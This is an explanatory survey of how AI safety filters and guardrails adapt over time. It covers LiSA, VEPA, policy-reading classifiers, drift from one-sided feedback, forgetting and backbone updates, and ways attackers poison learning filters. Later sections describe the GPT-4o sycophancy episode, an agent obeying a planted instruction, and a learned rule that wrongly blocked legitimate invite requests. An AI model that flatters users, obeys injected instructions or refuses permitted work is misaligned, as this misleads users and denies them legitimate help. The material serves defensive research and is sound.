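A broad rule qualifies only if enough evidence supports it. LiSA counts the reports that agree with the rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. If every possible accuracy was equally likely before the reports, the rule's accuracy given the reports follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The confidence score is a lower quantile of this distribution, so it is deliberately pessimistic. At the 10% quantile, for example, the rule's true accuracy has only a 10% chance of being below the score.

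With s supporting reports and no contradictions, the chance that the accuracy is below x is x^(s+1), so the 10% quantile is 0.1^(1/(s+1)). One supporting report gives 0.1^(1/2) = 0.32, and twenty give 0.1^(1/21) = 0.90. A plain success rate would be 100% in both cases.

| Supporting reports, no contradictions | Score at the 10% quantile | Score at the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
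| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Kim and colleagues use the 5% quantile and require a score of at least 0.55. With no contradictions, a rule needs five supporting reports, since four fall just short. It needs about seven with one contradiction and about fifteen with five. Operators can set a higher threshold for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them, but Kim and colleagues didn't show that this reliably controls the two kinds of error.

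The score can overstate the evidence for a rule. The procedure in the paper's appendix puts all of a day's reports in one group, and each broad rule from that group starts with the group's counts. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, seven of which should have been refusals. A new rule against sharing medical details would start with seven supporting reports and one contradiction, enough to pass, even if only two of the reports concerned medical details.

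The threshold does not apply to local rules. Kim and colleagues reason that a rule about a disputed boundary will always have contradictions nearby, so the threshold would remove the rules that matter most there. But two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create local rules, so a single mistaken report can put a local rule into the prompt the next day.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. They simulated five or ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, and measured F1 on separate cases after each day. In the noisy tests, they reversed some of the reported labels at random. These are the final averages with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the classifier:

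| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieval of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The confidence score mainly protects against bad feedback. When the labels were correct, removing it made little difference. F1 was 0.959 without the score and 0.931 without local rules. When 20% of the labels were wrong, removing the score lowered F1 from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with a plain success rate lowered F1 to 0.883.

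The simulation gave LiSA better feedback than it would probably get in deployment. At the end of each day, LiSA received a report on every mistake it had made, including every harmful request it had let through. Real users rarely report those requests, so a deployed version's rules would tend to become more lenient. The wrong labels in the simulation were also random, whereas false reports from people with a common aim would be wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

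The weights, the instructions for writing rules and the confidence threshold stay fixed. People choose the threshold and supply the reports, but nobody approves a rule before it takes effect, which makes LiSA a form of online adaptation. An operator could easily add an approval step, since anyone can read the rules. LiSA rebuilds its memory from stored drafts at each refresh, so a removed rule may return unless staff also delete its draft and the reports behind it.

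A system can avoid depending on user reports by having another model look for mistakes. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge an agent's completed tasks. When the judge found harm, the system wrote a security rule and added it to the agent's prompt for later tasks. Automated attackers that rewrote their prompts after each failure succeeded against an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash 98% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with the older filter Llama Guard 3, and 17.8% with the learned rules. On Kimi K3, which resisted more attacks even without the rules, the rules reduced the attackers' success rate from 19% to 10%. These rules guide the agent itself instead of a separate filter, but the results support using adaptation against attackers who adapt. The system cannot learn from harmful tasks that the judge considers harmless.

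### Formal rules and a verifier

Rules written in ordinary language can contradict each other, and people may not notice until the rules apply to the same request. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with rules that a computer can execute and check. Four of LiSA's developers also worked on VEPA.

VEPA guards the actions of AI agents. A language model first converts each action into a record with eight fields: who acts, what they do, with which data, for which recipient and purpose, with what authorization, in what context and with which tool. Every field takes its values from a fixed list. A rule pairs conditions on these fields with a decision. For example, a rule might refuse any action in which the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

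After a set of decisions, VEPA receives the correct labels for some of them. A language model then proposes rules to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge. A separate program, the verifier, checks that each rule uses only existing fields and values, and that no two rules with opposite decisions can apply to the same action. It considers every action that the fields can describe, including those that have never occurred.

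Suppose the model proposes a rule that allows all messages to auditors. A confidential file for an external auditor would match both this rule and the rule against sending confidential data outside. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as the reason. The model can then propose a narrower rule, such as one that allows only non-confidential messages to auditors.

The verifier can accept a change that breaks decisions the filter used to get right. VEPA measures how many past failures a proposal repairs and how many correct decisions it breaks, then selects the proposal whose lower score is highest. If both scores are plain proportions, this can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the record contains 20 failures and 180 correct decisions. Proposal A repairs 18 failures and breaks 18 correct decisions, so it scores 90% on both measures. Proposal B repairs 16 failures and breaks nothing,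 so it scores 80% and 100%. VEPA would choose A, even though A leaves the total number of errors at 20 and B cuts it to 4. An operator who cares more about stability could set a limit on broken decisions, similar to SESG's 5-point limit.

A verified rule doesn't take effect until it also has enough evidence. VEPA uses the same kind of calculation as LiSA, but it estimates the rule's error rate and requires a pessimistic upper estimate of that rate to be low enough. Its counts are more meaningful than LiSA's because VEPA runs the rule on all its stored labelled actions and counts only those to which the rule applies. It recalculates the counts from scratch whenever a rule changes, and it deactivates a rule if later labels contradict it too often. However, the stored actions include the failures that prompted the rule, so some of the evidence supports the rule because it was written to fix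 those failures.

In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the active rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of actions. On the actions they covered, F1 was 0.81 on one collection and 0.76 on another, ahead of the best alternative by 0.02 and 0.09. VEPA's lead over LiSA was clearer when Nguyen and colleagues mixed the three collections:

| Test on mixed tasks | VEPA | LiSA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 |
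| 10% of the labels wrong | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. For software that writes its own rules, checking the rules against each other therefore seems to matter more than waiting for more evidence.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the language model has filled in the record. If the model records an external recipient as internal, the rule will allow the message every time it receives that record. VEPA also can't express a distinction that none of its fields record. When no rule matches an action, which happens for 11% to 20% of actions, VEPA passes it to another system, such as an ordinary language model. People choose the fields, their permitted values, the verifier and the evidence threshold, all of which stay fixed between updates. They also supply the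 labels, but they don't approve individual rules.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) uses the same approach without the verifier. GPT-4o checks every answer before the user sees it. When it finds a harmful one, another model writes a rule to catch similar requests earlier, based on either a text pattern or similarity to a known attack. The rule takes effect as soon as it passes a format check, and staff can later switch it off on a dashboard. In each trial of 520 attack prompts, the system wrote about 240 rules and let through 0.27% of the attacks. This low rate is mostly due to GPT-4o, which would have blocked the harmful answers even without the rules. The learned rules alone stopped 68.5% of unseen attacks.

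Letting staff review rules after they take effect is faster than requiring approval first, but 240 rules is a lot to review. A rule that blocks too much stays in force until someone finds it.

### A written policy read at run time

The simplest way to change a filter is to edit the policy it reads. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, October 2025) announced the release of two models that take a developer's written policy together with the text to classify. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a label. Staff can read this reasoning, which may help them find the clause behind a decision, although it doesn't prove that the clause caused it. The weights are public and stay fixed. If the bank wants to stop requests for gambling help, someone adds a paragraph to the policy, and the change applies from the next request.

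This flexibility reduces accuracy and adds delay. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on an internal OpenAI test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed adds that computing costs and delay can make the models impractical for checking all traffic. They are most useful when a policy is new and there are too few examples to train a classifier.

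Mistral, a French AI company, released a much smaller alternative in August 2026. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that handles text and images and answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a message promotes violence. The model assigns a number to each of the two possible answers, and the score is

e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

If "yes" receives 1.2 and "no" receives 0.4, the score is 0.69. This is above the standard threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags the message. The model answers without reasoning first, so it needs much less computation. But a policy with twenty clauses needs either twenty questions or one question that combines them.

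Mistral trained the model on the same text with different questions so that its answers would depend on the question. For a message that encourages someone to burn down a house, the correct answer is "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a related category that the message doesn't fit. The full training set had about 54 million examples. Mistral then tested the model on a separate set of categories, with pairs such as physical violence and kidnapping, where it had an F1 of 91.3%.

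Mistral offers no hosted service for Shieldstral, the filter described in *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so operators run it on their own computers. Unlike the supplier of a hosted moderation model, Mistral therefore can't replace the weights an operator is using. The operator's staff can still change the filter's behaviour by rewording a question.

Testing whether a filter can tell violence from kidnapping checks how well it recognizes subject matter, but policies also contain exceptions. For example, a medical service may allow educational pictures containing nudity that a family service forbids. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers have usually trained and tested image filters under a single policy, so the tests couldn't measure whether a filter would follow a different one.

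*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, which tests whether filters change their decisions correctly when the policy changes. It pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. To label the cases, three models described each image's contents, and fixed rules then determined whether each policy allowed it. The test reports F1 and a "policy shift score", which gives credit only when a filter correctly changes its decision on the same image. A filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of allowed and forbidden cases, but a policy shift score of zero.

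| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-7B had the highest policy shift score of the six specialised filters, at only 10.5. These filters mostly reacted to what was in the picture and ignored the change in policy. An operator who relaxed the written policy for a medical service might therefore see almost no change in what the filter blocked.

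Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of examples with the same image but different policies. Training penalises the model unless its score for blocking is clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image. On policies unlike those in its training data, the model was less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash (69.9% against 78.3%) but still had a higher policy shift score. Specialised training made it more responsive to policy changes without always making it more accurate under new policies.

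The test concentrates on images close to the boundary, so filters would probably do better on ordinary pictures. It also didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text, or Shieldstral, so it doesn't show how well those two follow exceptions. It does show that an operator has to test a new policy on pairs of cases where the decision should change, as well as on cases where it should stay the same.

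When an operator adapts a filter by editing its policy, the person who edits the policy makes the main decision. The operator's own tests, such as a trial in shadow mode, are the only check before the edit reaches users.

The four routes differ in how quickly a change takes effect, how easily staff can undo it, and how much they can learn by reading it:

| Route | Speed | Reversibility | Readability of the change |
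|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (SESG) | 16 to 24 hours per confirmed threat, by the developer's figures | Good if staff keep the old weights, but undoing a round removes everything it taught | Low: staff can read the training examples but not the new weights |
| Memory around a fixed classifier (LiSA) | The next daily refresh, once a broad rule has enough support | Good if staff also delete the drafts and reports behind a rule | High for the rule, lower for its effect, because the classifier interprets it |
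| Formal rules (VEPA) | The next update, once a rule has passed the verifier and has enough evidence | Very good: staff can switch off a single rule | Very high: software can list every stored case that a rule affects |
| Written policy read at run time (gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral) | The next request | Very good: staff can restore the old text | High for the text, but only tests show whether the filter follows it |

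## How an adapting filter drifts without an attacker

A filter that adapts by any of these routes can drift from its approved policy even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Users report some kinds of mistake far more often than others, training on new cases can make the filter worse on old ones, and small permitted losses can add up over many releases. Retraining also changes some decisions at random, and another team or company can replace the model that supplies the filter's input.

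### One-sided feedback

Suppose that in one week a filter wrongly blocks 50 requests and misses 50 that it should have blocked. Users appeal 40 of the wrongful blocks because they didn't get the answer they wanted, but they report only 1 of the misses. If the software that updates the filter counts every report equally, it will loosen the filter, even though the filter was too strict as often as it was too lenient.

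Adaptation will also keep loosening the filter for a long time. If users continue to report 80% of false blocks and 2% of misses, the two kinds of complaint balance only when there are 40 misses for every false block. For example, 5 false blocks and 200 misses a week produce 4 appeals and 4 reports of misses. The filter then makes 205 mistakes a week instead of 100, while complaints have fallen from 41 to 8. On a dashboard this looks like an improvement, because appeals and the flag rate have both fallen.

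Requiring more evidence before each change doesn't correct the imbalance. In LiSA, the system that turns user reports into written rules, a broad rule with no contradictions needs five supporting reports. At the reporting rates in the example, users would file five reports supporting a more lenient rule after about 6 false blocks, but five supporting a stricter rule only after about 250 misses.

The best-documented case of user feedback making a system behave worse involves a model rather than a filter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up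 and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

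The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because, much like the new reward, it measured users' approval. A trial of a filter has the same weakness if it relies on satisfaction, since most users will prefer the version that blocks them less. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data alone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

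In principle, an operator can correct for one-sided reporting by dividing each count by its reporting rate. In the example, 40 / 0.8 and 1 / 0.02 both give 50, the true number of mistakes of each kind. But the operator must have people read a sample of the allowed traffic to learn the reporting rate for misses. The correction is also unstable when reports are rare. With 50 misses a week and a 2% reporting rate, there would be no reports in more than a third of weeks, so the estimate would jump between 0, 50 and 100 even if the filter stayed the same. It is safer to use appeals to find individual mistakes, which staff confirm and fix, and to judge whether the whole filter is too strict or too lenient only from a random sample that people have labelled.

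### Forgetting

Training a filter on correctly labelled examples can still make it worse if the examples are all new cases. Training adjusts the filter's weights to reduce its errors on those examples, but the same weights determine its decisions on everything else. If the examples include no old attacks, training doesn't penalise a change that lets them through. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on older cases "forgetting".

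A toy filter shows how this happens. It adds up points for features of a request and blocks at 3 points or more. A fictional setting and a weapon are worth 2 points each, and a request for exact quantities is worth 0. The filter correctly blocks an old attack that has all three features and scores 4. It also blocks harmless war stories, which score 4 because they have a fictional setting and a weapon.

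Staff then retrain the filter on harmless war stories alone. Training lowers the value of a fictional setting and of a weapon to 1 point each, so the stories and the old attack both score 2 and get through. None of the stories asks for exact quantities, so training doesn't change the value of that feature. If staff had included the old attack in the training data, training could have raised that value to 2. The attack would then have scored 4 and the stories 2, and the filter would have blocked the attack and let the stories through.

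Operators can easily overlook forgetting in live traffic, because an old attack may be rare by the time the filter stops detecting it. Forgetting shows most clearly when staff resend an attack the filter used to block and it gets through.

Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, compared it with other approaches on motion data from smartphones. Their classifier had to recognise six activities, and they updated it on five groups of people in turn. They measured forgetting as the gap between the classifier's best and final accuracy on each group, averaged over the groups.

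| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new data only | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| Replay of old examples | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| A limit on how far each update can change old outputs | 88.5% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.4% | 0.00 |

Replay made little difference here, and with only three runs per method, the gap between 1.01 and 0.85 could be due to chance. The five groups performed the same activities, so there was probably little conflict between old and new data. A filter that learns about gambling after learning about weapons might forget much more, or less, and we can't tell which from a small sensor dataset. The classifier that stopped learning after the first group forgot nothing but was the least accurate, which shows why an operator shouldn't aim for zero forgetting alone.

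Sangfor's system, SESG, uses the fullest form of replay, retraining from the base model on all the data it has kept. The training set grows slowly. According to Ming and colleagues, the version deployed before the first round had about 200,000 training records, and each round keeps 50% to 70% of its 4,000 new ones. Six rounds therefore add at most 17,000 records, less than a tenth of the original number. Ming and colleagues didn't test the same filter without the old data, so their results don't show how much it would have forgotten.

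Replay can itself cause policy drift if the owners have changed the policy. Suppose they decide to allow medical questions that the filter used to block. Thousands of stored examples still carry the label "block", and each round of retraining teaches the filter the old policy again. Staff have to relabel or remove those examples before the next round.

A filter with fixed weights can also stop applying old lessons. LiSA puts only a few rules into the prompt for each request, so as its memory grows, a newer rule that seems more relevant can displace the older one that would have led to the right decision.

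### Small losses that add up

Operators have to tolerate some drop in test scores when they update a filter, because scores vary by chance. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests in the long run will usually catch between 93% and 97% of them in a test of 500. SESG's release rule, for example, allows F1 on an earlier threat to fall by up to 5 points from the previous version.

If every release used the full five-point allowance, a filter that started at 98 would score 68 after six releases, and every release would pass. Using the same test cases each time wouldn't prevent this, because the rule compares each score only with the previous one, so the passing score would also fall after each release.

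An anchor set closes this gap because staff use it to compare every version with the same reference version. If the reference scores 98 and no version may score more than 5 points lower, the first release passes at 93 and the second fails at 88. The total loss on the anchor set can't exceed 5 points, however many releases follow.

Researchers have studied the same problem in medical software, where they call it "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a developer who submits a series of versions, each acceptable compared with the current one but slightly worse than those before. A developer might do this with good intentions, such as making the software cheaper by using fewer measurements. Under a rule that compared each version only with the latest approved one, the final version was significantly worse than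 the first at both detecting disease and ruling it out. Rules that compared each version with every earlier approved version controlled the decline. The simulation was designed to produce a decline, so it doesn't show how often one happens in practice.

Comparing with every earlier version, rather than a single old one, also limits how much of an improvement a filter can later lose. If a filter's score rises from 90 to 98, allowing a 5-point drop from the original version would let it fall to 85. Applying the same allowance to the best approved version raises the minimum to 93.

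Losses can add up in the same way when a test measures changes in the filter's output instead of its score. The limit on updates in Ariq and Shahid's experiment works like this. Before accepting an update, software runs the old and new versions on stored cases that it has kept out of training. For a filter that either blocks or allows, it would calculate the distance

D = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

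where p is the old probability of blocking and q is the new one. The software looks at the case with the largest distance. If that distance exceeds the budget, which was 0.05 in the experiment, it tries mixtures of the old and new weights and keeps the one closest to the new version that stays within the budget.

Suppose a filter blocks requests when the probability is above 0.5, and it gives an old attack a probability of 0.9. An update that lowers this to 0.8 has a distance of 0.037 and passes. Four more updates lower it to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, each with a distance between 0.020 and 0.026, so they also pass. The filter now allows the attack. The distance from the original 0.9 to 0.4 is 0.55, eleven times the budget. Ariq and Shahid warn that acceptable changes can accumulate like this, and they recommend a cumulative budget and regular comparison with a stable reference. In the example,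 comparing each update with the original filter would have stopped the second one, because its distance from the original is 0.12.

A loss of 30 points also requires every release to lower F1. If each release moved F1 up or down at random by about 2 points, the total change after six releases would typically be about 5 points (2 × √6), and a gain would be as likely as a loss. A steady decline needs a persistent cause, such as one-sided feedback or forgetting. Frequent releases make such a decline harder to see. A filter that loses 0.2 points at each of 50 weekly releases is 10 points worse after a year, but each loss is too small to stand out in an ordinary test.

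Ming and colleagues' published scores show no such collapse. These are the F1 scores for the five threats that SESG learned before its final round:

| Threat | When first learned | Lowest later score | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical safety | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
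| Role-play | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

The largest reported drop in a single release on general safety benchmarks was on OpenAIM, where F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the fourth round, then returned to 77.0 in the fifth. The release rule covers earlier threats but not these benchmarks, so it wouldn't have stopped a larger fall. Six rounds in about three months is also a short record. The scores probably stayed high because SESG retrains on its old data, and a filter that used the same release rule without this retraining might not do as well.

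### Random changes on retraining

A filter can keep the same score and still change many of its decisions. Training starts from partly random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, and many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce filters that agree on most requests but differ on some, and staff usually could not give a user a reason for the difference.

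Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to or better than a good public model's. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

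The 34% figure counts every text on which at least one of the 35 versions disagreed with the others, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single update. An operator who replaces one version with another needs the average disagreement between two versions, which was 8.3% for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. At 8.3%, two versions would differ on 83 of 1,000 texts. On each, one version is right and the other wrong, so if the two are equally accurate, the update corrects about 41 old mistakes and introduces about 41 new ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

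These rates are probably much higher than an operator would see on ordinary traffic. Gomez and colleagues chose datasets that are difficult for classifiers, and on three of the four, the public model they used as a standard was right only 58% to 68% of the time. Most requests to a chat assistant are clearly harmless, and two versions of a filter would rarely disagree about them. The classifiers were also small by current standards. But difficulty doesn't explain all the disagreement, since versions also disagreed on texts that human annotators labelled unanimously.

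The disagreement also varied by subject. For the first classifier, decisions depended on the seed for about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin more often in cases about some groups than others. They argue that such arbitrary decisions violate procedural fairness even when they happen to be correct. In practice, someone running a filter would see a user's request work last week and fail today, although the policy and the test scores had not changed.

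Retraining from the base model, the main remedy for forgetting, can make this worse because it discards the previous version's weights and makes all the random choices afresh. Continuing from the previous weights would probably preserve more individual decisions, but it protects less against forgetting. Ming and colleagues report F1 for each version, so SESG's stable scores don't show how many individual decisions changed between versions.

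Reusing the same seed is not enough, because new training data still changes the course of training. A better option is to train several versions and take a majority vote. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, the 35 versions split on average by about 30 to 5 on the texts they disagreed about, so a vote would give most of these texts the same result each time. Voting multiplies the computation by the number of versions. An operator could limit this by voting only on requests close to the threshold, and could send those with a nearly even split to a person.

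### Changes beneath the filter

A filter's decisions can also change without retraining if it takes its input from another model and that model changes. This can affect filters that read embeddings and probes that read the main model's activations, but not filters that read plain text.

In the embedding experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, simulated perturbations cut a toxicity classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier like this one multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, and it is confident when the total is far from zero in either direction. Confidence stayed high because random changes can turn a large positive total into a large negative one. An operator who sent only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would therefore have missed most of the errors.

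Sahoo and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings, shifted them all in one direction, or rotated them. At the largest size they tested, each change reduced the classifier to near-random performance. The result for the shift is hard to explain, because adding the same numbers to every embedding adds nearly the same amount to every score. Toxic comments should still score higher than harmless ones, and ROC-AUC should barely change.

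Tests on real model changes give more varied results. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and then altered the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most often, and probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that merely sound harmful degraded least. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model still worked on its distilled successors (models trained to imitate a stronger one), although the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

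However, ROC-AUC can miss the failure that matters most to an operator, because it measures whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while the filter's decisions depend on whether each score is above a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of their probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with publicly released successors. In the worst case, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. ROC-AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

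A modest shift in scores can make a filter flag many more harmless prompts. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations and the threshold stays fixed, it is only 1.0 above the new average, and the filter flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The ranking of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't change, because all scores rise by the same amount, so ROC-AUC stays the same.

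The worst case came from replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which few operators would do to a running service. The four updates from one instruction-tuned release to the next are closer to ordinary practice:

| Update | False-block rate after the update, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged before | Harmful prompts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% |
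| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B Instruct | 2.3 times | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B Instruct | 1.0 times | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% | 74.1% |

The Mistral update is the most worrying of the four. It halved the filter's detection rate, and because it also nearly eliminated false blocks, users would have had less to complain about. The Llama update would have been noticed sooner because it more than doubled false blocks.

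An operator can correct a shifted threshold without labeling new data. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, runs them through the new model and moves the threshold until the filter again flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this returned the false-block rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The same prompts can also help detect damaging changes. In the first phase of tests, a check based on the average and spread of their scores detected 92% of the damaging changes and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on ROC-AUC detected only 2% of the damaging changes.

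Moving the threshold doesn't help if the update has damaged the ranking, as fine-tuning often did in Duan's tests. Retraining the probe on the new model's activations recovered most of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and learns to convert the new activations back into the old form. It repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried it on, and Duan concluded that none also needed its scores recalibrated.

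Shire and Kim's results contradict that conclusion for filters with a fixed threshold. After the conversion was fitted one way, the false-block rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. With another way of fitting it, this happened in 13 of the 27. The results disagree because Duan used a different measure, counting a repair as successful if it restored ROC-AUC. An operator who uses such a conversion should therefore set the threshold again, then run a stored set of labelled harmful prompts to check that the filter still catches them.

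## How people can steer a filter that learns from them

If a filter learns from its users, anyone who can send it requests or report its mistakes can influence what it blocks next. One-sided feedback can shift a filter by accident, but people who know it learns can also mislead it on purpose. They don't need access to its weights or written policy, because the operator's own software updates the filter using their requests and reports.

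Some people manipulate a filter so that it lets harmful requests through. Others want it to block legitimate requests, such as questions about a competitor's product or a political movement they oppose. Blocking legitimate requests can also help harmful ones get through, since an operator may loosen or switch off a filter that blocks too many of them.

### Spam filters, network monitors and Tay

In 2008, long before chat assistants had filters, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated an attack on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes was an email filter that organisations could retrain every week on the mail they received. It scored each word by how often the word had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. For example, if a filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appeared in 10 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones,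 the word's raw spam score is 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.10. If 100 new spam messages also contain the word, its score rises to about 0.55, and the filter becomes more likely to flag real invoices.

When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. A narrower attack aimed to block one expected message, such as a rival company's bid. Attackers who could guess only 30% of the words in that message changed the filter's decision in 60% of cases. All the training labels were correct, because the attack messages really were spam. The 1% figure understates the effort, though, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, they contained about six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

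Patient attackers can avoid such a conspicuous burst by acting gradually. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learns what normal traffic on a large network looks like and reports deviations from it. If attackers add traffic while the detector is learning, it comes to accept more variation as normal and may miss a later attack. In the experiments, letting the traffic grow by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attackers a 50% chance of escaping detection. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that gradual attacks needed much less added traffic than sudden ones and took only moderately longer. Each retraining made the detector accept the last increase as normal, so the increases could add up, much as small permitted losses do when an operator compares each version only with its predecessor.

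The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from conversations. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack by some of them. Some of its worst posts were text that users had asked it to repeat, so the case is better evidence of how quickly people can organise than of how much they taught the system.

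### Attacks on safety filters that learn

A real attack can cause a safety system to learn the wrong rule. Noor and Jiang (*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, 2026) tested Self-Evolving Defense (SED), Le and colleagues' system that writes a security rule whenever a model judges that an agent has caused harm. In their experiment, an agent followed a planted instruction and gave an outsider access to a private channel. SED correctly identified the harm but wrote a rule that treated adding people as dangerous, even when an authorised user had asked for it.

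With this single episode in SED's memory, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 without it. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts. An operator who tested only whether the defence stopped attacks would have found nothing wrong.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, compared with 36% in the first batch. Both batches used the same five tasks in a simulated workplace chat. The method works only if the initial attack succeeds, and three of the five models that Noor and Jiang considered resisted it. Later harmless use raised the success rate to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in SED's memory.

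More direct attempts to corrupt SED failed. For example, false claims of harm in the agent's data did not fool the judge in any of 10 cases, because it evaluated the agent's actual actions. However, the judge sometimes classified ordinary actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful when nobody was attacking, so an overly broad rule does not prove manipulation.

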